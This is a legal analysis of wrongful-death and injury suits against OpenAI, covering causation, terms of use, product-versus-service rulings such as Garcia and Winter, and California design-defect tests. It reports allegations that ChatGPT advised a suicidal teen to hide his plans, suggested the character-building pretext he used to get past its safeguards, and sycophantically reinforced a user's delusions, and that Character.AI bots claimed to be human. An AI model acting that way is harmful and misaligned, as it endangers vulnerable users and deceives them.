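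OpenAI will find it harder to defend itself by arguing that people ignored Adam's cries for help. If a jury believes the messages the Raines quote, OpenAI would be blaming other people for missing signs that ChatGPT had advised Adam to hide. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told NBC News that OpenAI had "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life", when ChatGPT allegedly gave him a pep talk.

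### Misuse and the terms of use

OpenAI pleads that, if the death had any identifiable cause, it was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to NBC News, the company relies on rules that require users under 18 to have the consent of a parent or guardian. The rules also forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, or to bypass its safeguards. Users accept that they use it at their sole risk and agree not to treat its output as their only source of facts. TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that OpenAI also cites its FAQ page, which tells users to verify what ChatGPT writes.

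The argument has some force. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't supervise each of them, so it sets rules, builds safeguards and expects people not to get around them. The maker of a power saw may not be liable if it fitted a guard and the owner took it off. The Raines themselves say in their complaint that Adam got answers by pretending he was building a character, so the parties largely agree that he got around the safeguards.

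The two sides disagree about whether that was misuse. Edelson replied that Adam had broken the rules by "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". If the complaint is right, ChatGPT itself suggested the workaround Adam used to get past its safeguards, and the Model Spec's instruction to assume good intentions had left that workaround open. A TribLive columnist called the result "guardrails any teenager can bypass".

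"Unforeseeable" is the least convincing term in OpenAI's list. The company had a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm, written guidance on how the model should answer suicidal users, and a classifier that could detect their messages, so it evidently expected some people to use ChatGPT this way. That does not settle whether misuse or the suicide itself could break the chain of causation.

The terms are weaker as a contract against Adam than against an adult. California's Family Code lets minors cancel most contracts, and lets their heirs do so if they die. The parental consent rule is also harder for OpenAI to rely on if, as the Raines allege, ChatGPT had saved Adam's age in its memory. Zane Shamblin was 23, so his parents can't use the rule on minors, and the cap on OpenAI's liability is a bigger obstacle for them. But California's Supreme Court decided in 1964 that a car dealer's contract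 could not limit its strict liability for injuries. Companies have a better chance of limiting their liability for negligence by contract, so the terms will help OpenAI more if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service.

The terms are also a poor substitute for a warning. Kerschner and colleagues, who advise companies facing such suits, write that failure-to-warn claims often depend on how visible, timely and frequent a warning was, not just on whether it appeared in the terms of service. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT's referrals to crisis lines met those criteria, but the referrals did not include a warning to Adam or his parents that long conversations with ChatGPT might themselves be dangerous.

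### The defenses in the answer

OpenAI's answer combines these arguments with others that would limit or end its liability in different ways.

| Argument | What OpenAI relies on | Effect if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No causation | Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and the full chat history | Defeats the claims for his death |
| Misuse | Broken rules and evaded safeguards | Reduces liability or ends it |
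| Adam's own fault | His failure to heed warnings or get help | Reduces damages |
| Fault of others | Their failure to respond to "obvious signs of distress" | Assigns them part of the blame |
| Limitation of liability | The terms of use | Limits or bars damages |
| Section 230 | Federal protection for online services | Bars the claims it covers |
| Adequate testing | Mental health tests before GPT-4o's release | Counters the claim of carelessness |

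OpenAI could benefit from several of these arguments without winning the case. California juries can divide fault by percentage, and a defendant generally pays only its own share of damages for losses such as companionship. If a jury valued that loss at $10 million and assigned OpenAI 40% of the fault, OpenAI would pay $4 million. Evidence about Adam's earlier condition and the people around him could therefore greatly reduce what OpenAI owes, even if the jury found that GPT-4o was defective.

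The testing argument matters mainly for negligence and punitive damages. OpenAI says GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing. The Raines dispute this because they believe the original tests used only single prompts. They can also quote an OpenAI developer who, according to The Decoder, called the model "insufficiently aligned", meaning its behavior did not match what its makers intended. Discovery should show what the original tests covered and whether any resembled Adam's conversations.

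### Where defense lawyers expect the claims to fail

In early 2026 defense lawyers made an argument that does not depend on Adam's case. Kerschner and colleagues, of the firm Arnold & Porter, gave the most detailed version in January. They accept that courts have let some claims about the design of social media platforms proceed despite Section 230 and the First Amendment, but they argue that such claims still face the ordinary limits of tort law. They wrote that no court had adopted a general duty or a general theory of defect for AI systems. The judge in Raine had not decided those questions, and the parties in Garcia had settled before the court reached the merits.

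The absence of rulings helps the plaintiffs too, since the judge in San Francisco does not appear to have rejected their theories either.

In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings had designed its platform to be addictive, because it read New York law as requiring a physical injury for product liability. The families of people who died would meet that requirement, but Allan Brooks might not, since he alleges delusions, financial loss and damage to his reputation. The decision doesn't bind California courts, but OpenAI could use it to argue that the delusion cases are weaker than the death cases.

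Kerschner and colleagues expect design defect claims to depend on whether plaintiffs can show a feasible alternative design, meaning a safer version that OpenAI could have built, such as one with hard refusals or automatic disengagement. Arguing that chatbots are flattering or hard to put down would not be enough. The plaintiffs' task may be easier than this suggests in California, where one of the two tests for a design defect doesn't require an alternative design.

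For failure to warn, they say defendants are likely to ask whether the company knew or could have known of the risk at the time, whether the risk was already obvious, and whether a warning would have changed what the user did. The last question is hard to answer about someone who has died, especially if that person had already ignored messages urging them to get help.

Some plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI took on a duty to protect users when it set up safety teams and promised to look after users' well-being. Kerschner and colleagues reply that general statements about safety are not enforceable promises, and that plaintiffs would have to show a specific commitment that someone reasonably relied on. OpenAI has also denied that it had a duty to warn in a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's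 Crimes*.

Causation could be the hardest requirement to meet, because plaintiffs must show that a specific feature caused a specific person's injury. Lawyers for drug and tobacco companies have long argued that evidence of a risk doesn't prove that the product harmed a particular user, and the same argument would apply here. Expert evidence that sycophancy can worsen delusions might help Brooks, but it would not establish why Adam Raine died.

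Kerschner and colleagues concede that these claims may survive early motions, and they warn AI companies to expect close scrutiny of features that prolong conversations or fail to disengage. They also caution that public statements, including responses to litigation, can become evidence. This applies to OpenAI, which has publicly blamed a dead 16-year-old for breaking its terms of use.

The National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, described competing views about whether liability standards should apply to AI tools at all. It also discussed the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025 that would impose product liability standards on AI developers. Defendants can ask why Congress would need such a bill if existing law already covered them, while plaintiffs can cite it as evidence that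 companies should have foreseen the danger.

### Refusing everyone or monitoring everyone

Another argument concerns how broad liability would affect people who are not in court. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week. According to OpenAI data cited in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in any given week. If that share held for 900 million users, it would come to about 1.35 million people. Some of them may have no therapist, or may not want to tell anyone they know. PolitiFact cites research that people find chatbots an attractive and affordable alternative to counseling.

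Under broad liability, a developer would pay when a conversation about suicide ended in a death but earn nothing extra when one helped someone through a crisis. Its simplest protection would be to refuse to discuss suicide with anyone. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, before the Raines sued, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that the company had trained ChatGPT not to cut off such conversations because users found that jarring. ChatGPT was supposed to keep talking and direct them to help. The Raines want a court order that would prevent this by requiring ChatGPT to end a conversation whenever methods of self-harm came up.

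In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax restrictions it had introduced over mental health concerns, because they had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", PC Gamer reported.

A developer could instead watch for users in danger and alert someone, but at this scale even an excellent detector would make many mistakes. A detector that caught all 1.35 million people at risk and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would produce about 9 million false alarms a week, and roughly seven of every eight alerts would be wrong. If OpenAI sent each alert to the police or a relative, it would expose the private conversations of millions of users who were not at risk. In August 2025 the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times.

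Monitoring chats also carries legal risks. In September 2026 two users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors reviewed millions of private chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A proposed class action over the collection of children's data followed in October, as Bernard and Hendrix noted. OpenAI could face claims that it should have intervened in private conversations as well as claims that it had no right to look at them.

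The evidence that ChatGPT helps people in crisis is the weak point in this argument. NPR cites a survey in which three in ten American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for mental health, and a study in which as many as one in five teenagers and young adults did. These figures measure use, not how many people got better or how many would otherwise have gone to a friend or a doctor. NPR's example is Sophie Rottenberg, who confided her suffering only to ChatGPT before she died. Grace Berman, a psychotherapist quoted by PolitiFact, objects that people are making "mass scale emotional disclosures to systems that were never designed to be clinicians".

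OpenAI also has options between refusing everyone and monitoring everyone. Altman said in September 2025 that ChatGPT would stop discussing suicide with users under 18, while adults could still discuss it. That month OpenAI also introduced parental controls, which send parents safety notifications about their teenagers. In February OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to be notified if the user seemed to need support, along with tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. The trusted contact feature would reduce the privacy problem because users would decide in advance whether OpenAI could alert anyone, and whom.

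The plaintiffs can point out that OpenAI announced many of these changes only after the Raines sued, which suggests that the threat of liability can lead to safer design without turning distressed people away. OpenAI says it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation".

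## Is a chatbot a product, or are its words a service or an idea?

The strict liability claims against OpenAI will fail if ChatGPT is a service or if the harm came from ideas in its replies. The families would then have to rely mainly on negligence. Classifying ChatGPT as a product can also expose more companies to liability, because product liability extends to the maker of a defective component. Microsoft, which the plaintiffs are also suing, therefore has its own reason to oppose that classification.

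Classifying a chatbot as a product matters more for what the families have to prove than for whether they can seek punitive damages. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides, warns that the classification would bring in a body of law that some call "highly punitive". But in California, punitive damages depend on how the defendant behaved, and plaintiffs can seek them in negligence cases too.

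### Charts, mushrooms and electricity

American judges often start with the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It isn't binding, but courts can adopt it. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way to tangible property. Services don't count, even when a company sells them. In California, the judge decides whether something is a product, as Judge Carolyn Kuhl noted in *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles County Superior Court ruling on claims that social media platforms had addicted children.

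Information is also hard to classify because it can be sold inside a physical object. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after they relied on it to pick wild mushrooms, ate them and fell seriously ill. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the physical book might be a product but the information in it was not, so an error in the text could not support strict liability. The judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use one. They added that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might belong in the same category as the charts.

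Kuhl gave that remark little weight because Winter did not involve software. OpenAI can rely more directly on Winter's main holding. If ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that his formula could break the encryption behind global payments, it gave false information, just as the mushroom book did. The plaintiffs can answer that ChatGPT is more like the compass, because a book doesn't remember its reader or ask follow-up questions. But a compass has only one function, and its failures are easy to identify.

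California's published appellate decisions support the plaintiffs more, and they bind Judge Ethan Schulman, who is overseeing the coordinated cases. In 1985 one court held that the publisher of a navigation chart could be strictly liable for leaving out the highest land near an airport. That year another court treated electricity as a product after a 7,000-volt surge gave a woman a severe shock at home. It reasoned that strict liability would improve safety and that the utility could spread the cost among its customers. These decisions show that a product in California can be intangible, and that information can sometimes make a product defective.

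Hardin v. PDX (2014) comes closest to the theory in the OpenAI suits. A woman went blind after taking a drug, and the pharmacy's software had left a serious warning out of the information it printed for her. She argued that the program was defective, not the information it produced. The appellate court let that theory go forward at an early stage without adopting it, and acknowledged that she might lose on it later. Kuhl pointed out that the feature that shortened the printed information was simple and worked the same way for everyone, which is much harder to say of a chatbot.

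### The Garcia ruling

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the first well-known ruling to apply product law to a chatbot. The case concerns Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. The ruling sets out the facts as the complaint alleged them. Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023, at 14, when it was rated for children of 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. The chatbot playing her asked him to stay faithful to her.

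Sewell became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the chatbot what it would think if he could "come home right now". It replied, "please do my sweet king". He died soon afterward.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Orlando. The defendants argued that the app was a service. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway, applying Florida law, refused to dismiss the product claims. According to *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026), the authorities she cited included a Florida decision that had treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim concerned the app's design, not ideas expressed in it.

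Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes Conway's reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

Both sides can use that sentence. Garcia's lawyers, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), announced that Character.AI's language model was itself "a product subject to product liability law". That goes further than Conway's wording, which applied product liability to the app but not to the ideas expressed in it. OpenAI can accept that distinction and argue that suits about what ChatGPT wrote concern ideas, and so fall outside product liability.

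The distinction is also not always clear. One alleged defect was the chatbots' human-like manner. They displayed an ellipsis as if typing, wrote "Uhm", and often insisted that they were real people. The ellipsis is part of the app, but "Uhm" and the claims to be human are text the model generated. When Conway let the claims against Google proceed, she accepted this human-like manner as an alleged defect without separating the interface from the words.

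Treating a chatbot as a product can also expose its suppliers to liability claims, as the claim against Google shows. Garcia alleged that engineers first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google later supplied computing power the app could not have existed without. Conway held that these allegations were enough to plead that Google had made a component of a defective product. Plaintiffs could try a similar argument against Microsoft, but they would have to show what it contributed to GPT-4o. A claim against a supplier of ordinary business services would be weaker than one against a company that helped build the model into the product.

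The defendants had no automatic right to appeal immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. FIRE, a free-speech group, criticizes Conway for declining at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Conway refused the defendants' request to appeal early in July 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026. That month the parties in Montoya, a Colorado suit against the same company, also told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, as Rinkerman notes in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026). No appeals court reviewed Conway's product ruling, and no jury considered whether Character.AI was defective.

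### The social media rulings

In late 2023 two California judges, Judge Kuhl in state court and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in federal court, reached different answers on whether social media platforms are products. Both were handling large groups of suits alleging that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were designed to keep children using them compulsively.

Kuhl ruled in October, under California law, that the platforms were not products. Strict liability had developed to help people who bought mass-produced goods, did not deal directly with the manufacturer and could not easily prove what it had done wrong. Social media companies deal directly with their users. Manufactured goods are also much the same for every buyer, while the platforms allegedly studied each child and adjusted what that child saw.

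She added that a jury would struggle to say what such a platform is for, which it needs to know to judge whether the design is defective. A grandmother might want to see pictures of her grandchildren, while a business might want customers. Kuhl wrote that using product liability would be "like trying to fit a four-dimensional peg into a three ...".

She dismissed all four product claims. Two were for strict liability, and the other two were for negligent design and negligent failure to warn, which the plaintiffs had also based on product law. She let a separate claim for ordinary negligence proceed.

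In her November ruling, Gonzalez Rogers assessed each platform's challenged functions separately. She asked whether each function resembled tangible property or was closer to "ideas, content, and free expression", as McWaters and Stubblefield quote her, and she let product claims over some functions proceed. The federal group combines suits from many states, so her ruling is not specifically about California law.

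Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, list endless feeds, notifications, default settings, and missing age checks and parental controls among the features the plaintiffs challenged. A missing parental control is easy to compare with a missing childproof cap, but the order in which a feed shows videos has no obvious physical counterpart.

Ulmer and his co-authors, who work at the law firm BakerHostetler, see a practical advantage in this approach for plaintiffs, who don't have to establish that software in general is a product. Even defendants who win may first have to hand over documents about design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments.

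On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury in Kuhl's group of cases found that the companies behind Instagram and YouTube were negligent in how they designed and ran the platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. The verdict shows that plaintiffs can win a case over digital design without strict liability, but it doesn't settle whether the platforms are products. Neither 2023 ruling appears to have led to an appellate decision on that question.

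### What the rulings mean for the San Francisco cases

Schulman doesn't have to follow any of these three judges. Kuhl's ruling is probably OpenAI's best precedent, because she applied California law to a coordinated group of cases with similar allegations. Much of her reasoning also fits ChatGPT better than Facebook. ChatGPT writes a different reply to each user, and people use it for anything from geometry homework to their most private troubles. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool, which helps its defense because it is hard to say what an ordinary user expects from something with so many uses.

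The comparison with navigation charts helps the plaintiffs more here than it did in Kuhl's case. She rejected it partly because the social media plaintiffs could not complain of inaccurate information without raising a Section 230 problem, and Section 230 covers only other people's content. The families suing OpenAI complain about text that ChatGPT generated, and some of them allege that it was false. But unlike the faulty chart, which showed every pilot the same error, ChatGPT's replies to Brooks were written for him alone.

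Kuhl's ruling also shows that the families could lose more than their strict liability claims if a court treats GPT-4o as a service. She dismissed claims for negligent design and negligent failure to warn, and complaints such as the Raines' plead both. If Schulman followed her closely, he could dismiss those two claims along with the two strict liability claims, and the plaintiffs would need to rewrite the negligence claims to focus on OpenAI's conduct. Kuhl did not decide whether a plaintiff could plead negligent failure to warn outside product law, so that claim might be harder to save than negligent design.

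Under Gonzalez Rogers's approach, the families could get past a demurrer if just one challenged feature of ChatGPT counted as a product. A California judge can't sustain a demurrer to only part of a claim, as Kuhl explained in her own ruling, so the whole design-defect claim would survive and OpenAI would need a separate motion to strike the rest. The obvious candidates are the missing age checks and parental controls. Those would help the parents of Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, but not Brooks or the parents of Zane Shamblin, because Brooks and Shamblin were adults. For their claims to survive, a feature such as memory, sycophancy or the lack of a hard stop would have to count as a product.

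Schulman could also postpone the question. Another California trial judge, Marcella McLaughlin, did so in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a tentative ruling issued three weeks after Kuhl's. She let a strict liability claim proceed simply because the plaintiffs alleged that Uber's app was a product, which they could try to support with evidence later. This is hard to reconcile with Kuhl's view that the judge decides the point as a matter of law, though a judge may reasonably want to know how a system works before classifying it. Postponement would help the plaintiffs, who would get discovery in the meantime.

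Some of the arguments about labels are weak. The social media plaintiffs pointed out that the companies had called their own platforms "products", and Kuhl replied that a company's choice of words doesn't decide the matter. By the same reasoning, OpenAI gains little by calling ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. The judge who granted coordination of the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product, though McWaters and Stubblefield, who are defense lawyers, take that title as a sign that courts are embracing the plaintiffs' arguments.

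OpenAI might cite a March 2023 decision that Facebook was more like a service than a product. The same authors note that the judge did not consider whether individual features, such as the recommendation algorithm, could be products. The decision therefore gives OpenAI little defense against a claim about a particular feature of ChatGPT.

Other courts may decide the question for chatbots first. Google has asked a federal court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's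 *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Neither court appears to have ruled. A decision in Florida could test whether Conway's reasoning about a role-playing app also applies to a general chatbot.

### Is agreeing with a delusion a design feature?

Sycophancy is the hardest of the alleged defects to classify. According to National Law Review, the coordinated suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and that it had a "sycophantic design". Both allegations concern the same conversations, but the first is about what ChatGPT wrote and the second is about how OpenAI built it.

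Suppose ChatGPT tells a man that his formula can break the world's encryption. Taken alone, the reply is a false statement about mathematics. If his whole case is that the statement misled him, Winter is a serious obstacle, because the mushroom book misled its readers too. The Restatement also criticizes the chart decisions and recommends treating false information as misrepresentation, a separate tort that might suit a claim over one false statement better than product liability.

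But the reply may also reflect a general tendency of the model. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in spring 2025, it evidently regarded excessive agreement as a fault in the model that it could correct for every user at once. Such a fault is much closer to a design defect than to an author's mistake about mushrooms.

Conway's reasoning in Garcia would support this second view, but it is too broad. She wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. Every chatbot reply is possible only because of how the developer built and trained the chatbot. If that made a reply part of the design, all of the chatbot's output would count as design, and her exception for ideas would never apply.

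A better test might be whether the plaintiff could show the defect without relying on his own conversation. Researchers could give GPT-4o thousands of false or delusional claims, measure how often it agreed, and compare that rate with an earlier model's or with that of a version trained on a different signal. If GPT-4o agreed far more often, that would be evidence about the design, and Brooks's chats would be needed only to show that the defect affected him. If GPT-4o usually challenged false beliefs but failed to challenge Brooks's, his complaint would be mostly about what it told him. No court has adopted this test, but it would sort the allegations roughly like this.

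| Alleged defect | Main evidence | Fit with product law |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | How people open an account | Good |
| No alert to a parent or crisis service | What OpenAI could detect and whom it could contact | Fairly good |
| Memory on by default | The setting and its effect on later replies | Mixed, because it personalizes the service |
| Sycophancy | Tests of the model across many conversations | Disputed |
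| A single false or harmful reply | The text of that reply | Poor |

Even good test results would not settle whether a chatbot is sycophantic, because someone has to decide when agreement is excessive. A user who says his relatives are plotting against him is probably deluded, but he might be right. Testers would have to judge which beliefs were false and which replies should have challenged them. Showing that a website lets a 13-year-old sign up without checking his age requires no such judgments.

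The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT was dangerous because it learned about each user, copied their style and adapted to their moods, but the more they stress this, the more ChatGPT resembles the tailored service that Kuhl described. To make it look like a product, they need to stress what was the same for everyone, such as the training signal, the default settings and the rule against quitting a conversation. The memory feature can support either view, because OpenAI turned it on for everyone but it worked differently for each person.

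### Negligence without a product

Kuhl thought negligence suited the social media cases better than strict liability, which is useful when a product has a fault that its maker didn't anticipate. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies had deliberately built features to keep children online and had known that these would cause harm. In Kuhl's words, the alleged defects were not "bugs" but "features". She reasoned that the jury should therefore look at what the companies did.

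This describes the suits against OpenAI fairly well. The Raines' strongest evidence is about OpenAI's decisions, including its instruction that the model not leave conversations about suicide. A negligence claim lets a jury consider those decisions together with OpenAI's tests, its ability to detect warning signs and its failure to alert anyone over several months. The jury would ask whether a reasonable company would have trained and released the model as OpenAI did. It would not have to decide whether sycophancy is part of the product or a quality of its replies.

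The drawback of a negligence claim for the plaintiffs is that OpenAI can defend its conduct and dispute that it owed a duty of care. If discovery shows that the company tested GPT-4o carefully by the standards of 2024 and missed a danger that others would also have missed, the claim could fail even though the model was dangerous. A strict liability claim for defective design could still succeed on the same evidence.

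Kuhl accepted some of the reasons for applying strict liability to social media, namely that it would make claims easier to prove, encourage safer behavior and spread the cost of injuries. But she said these reasons apply to almost any wrong, so if they were enough, virtually every tort would become a product claim. That is a fair objection to treating all software as a product, but it is less persuasive against Gonzalez Rogers's approach, which extends product law only to functions that resemble those of physical goods.

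### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which would classify AI systems as products. It would also create a federal product liability claim against their developers, on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. Developers could no longer defeat such a claim by calling a chatbot a service, but plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused the harm.

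The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it does not appear to have advanced further by December 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it. Unless Congress acts, Schulman will have to decide under California law whether ChatGPT, or any part of it, is a product.

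## What would make GPT-4o's design or warnings defective?

If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, the families will still have to show that it was defective. A death after months of conversation doesn't prove a defect. California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect, and they can separately claim that the maker failed to warn of a danger.

### California's two tests

Both tests come from Justice Tobriner's opinion for the California Supreme Court in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load began to tip. Coworkers shouted at him to jump, and a falling piece of lumber hit him after he did. He argued that the loader needed stabilizing arms, seat belts and a roll bar, while the maker blamed his inexperience and the steep ground. The jury sided with the maker, but the Supreme Court reversed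 because the trial judge had told jurors that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", which required Barker to prove too much.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Including foreseeable uses weakens OpenAI's misuse defense, because a maker has to allow for predictable uses of its product, including those its rules prohibit.

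Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its risks. Jurors may weigh how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer alternative was feasible, what that alternative would have cost, and what harm it would have done to the product and its users. The plaintiff has to show only that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it loses if the jury can't decide. Tobriner put this burden on the maker because it knows far more than the injured person about technical matters such as feasibility and cost.

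This makes California friendlier to plaintiffs than states that require them to prove a reasonable alternative design. These cases may depend on feasible alternatives, as defense lawyers say, but in San Francisco OpenAI would have to show that none was worth adopting. Tobriner also wrote that reasonable precautions don't protect a maker from strict liability if the jury concludes, with hindsight, that the design was unsafe.

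The notes to California's standard jury instructions, reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, add that the two tests are alternatives and that neither is a defense to the other. If GPT-4o was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, OpenAI couldn't escape liability by proving that it benefited other users.

### What an ordinary user expects from a chatbot

Tobriner accepted that consumers often don't know what to expect from a product because they have no idea how safe it could be. In 1994, in Soule v. General Motors, the same court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases in which users' everyday experience is enough to judge the design, without expert opinion on its merits. Drivers can expect a car not to explode while idling at a stoplight, but they have no such expectation about how a wheel assembly should bend in a particular collision, the issue in Soule.

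Users can have minimum expectations of GPT-4o even though, like the wheel assembly, it is hard for them to understand or predict. Few know how a reward signal works, and the same question can produce different answers on different days. But people who can't explain how brakes work still expect them to stop the car. Parents who let a 16-year-old use a homework program probably expect that it won't ask him to hide his suicide plans from his family, and jurors would not need an engineer's testimony to see that. The allegations about Adam Raine's and Zane Shamblin's last conversations fit the consumer expectations test well.

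Allan Brooks's case fits the consumer-expectations test less well, because people disagree about how encouraging a chatbot should be and many have noticed that chatbots flatter them. To decide whether GPT-4o agreed with Brooks too readily, a jury would want to know how OpenAI trained it, how other models behave and what a less agreeable version would have been like. Those are matters for experts, so sycophancy and memory belong mostly under the risk-benefit test. Users' knowledge of the flattery wouldn't defeat a claim under that test. In 1972 the court held that a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though anyone could see the hole.

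OpenAI will probably ask Schulman to keep the consumer-expectations test from the jury, arguing that users don't share a single set of expectations for a tool with so many uses. If he agrees, the families would lose their simplest argument but keep the test that puts the burden of proof on OpenAI.

### Can anyone identify an alternative design?

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes an objection that developers may raise to any design-defect analysis. An engineer can identify a failed valve and propose a better one, but a language model's reply comes from a huge number of numerical settings adjusted during training, and nobody can identify the ones responsible for a particular sentence. If no identifiable piece of programming produced the words, it may be impossible to say what OpenAI should have built differently.

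The objection describes the technology fairly, but it is weaker as a legal argument. Tobriner wrote that plaintiffs can often use circumstantial evidence to show that a product fell below consumers' expectations, even when the accident makes it impossible to identify the specific defect. Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI's inability to explain its own model would count against it, because OpenAI has the burden of proof.

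The plaintiffs also don't need to find the faulty numbers, because people at OpenAI made the choices that shaped them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the choice of reward signals and their weights "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training".

Changing the training rewards is the best candidate for an alternative design. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025, it restored the version from a few days earlier. Anyone harmed by the update could name that version as the safer alternative. The Raines, whose son died before the update, would have to propose a different alternative.

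OpenAI could also have left memory off by default, or used it to make the model more careful. For example, a saved note that a user had described a suicide attempt could have triggered stricter replies in every later chat. OpenAI acknowledged that memory sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, but said it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

Session limits would be simple to build. By October 2025, ChatGPT was showing reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Users can easily dismiss a reminder, though, and a hard limit would also interrupt a programmer working on a long task. A limit for minors, or one that applied only after signs of distress, would be easier to justify.

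Crisis routing sends a conversation to a different model when the system detects acute distress. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports OpenAI's September 2025 announcement that it was starting to do this with reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently. GPT-5 did not exist when Adam died, but OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so the jury would have to decide whether routing his chats to that model would have been safer.

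The objection is stronger on causation. To prove that ChatGPT's memory feature contributed to what it told Brooks, for example, an expert might rerun his conversations with memory switched off and compare the replies. The expert would need many runs because replies vary. The plaintiffs would also need OpenAI to provide access to the version Brooks used, since the company has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The parties are therefore likely to fight early in the case over preserving old models.

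### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began fully withdrawing the update, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that this behavior raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

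The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a trial liked it, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings, which it later called "the wrong call". It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

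The admission that staff already knew of the risk may help the plaintiffs more than the withdrawal does. The update was fully live for only a few days, and OpenAI has not conceded that the version it restored, which it describes as "more balanced", was dangerously sycophantic. Neither statement gives a figure for how often either version agreed with users when it shouldn't have. A jury would need that comparison to judge the version of GPT-4o that most of the plaintiffs used most of the time.

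### OpenAI's October 2025 comparison

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) comes closer to providing one. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models, including GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran automated tests of more than 1,000 conversations each on two versions of GPT-5.

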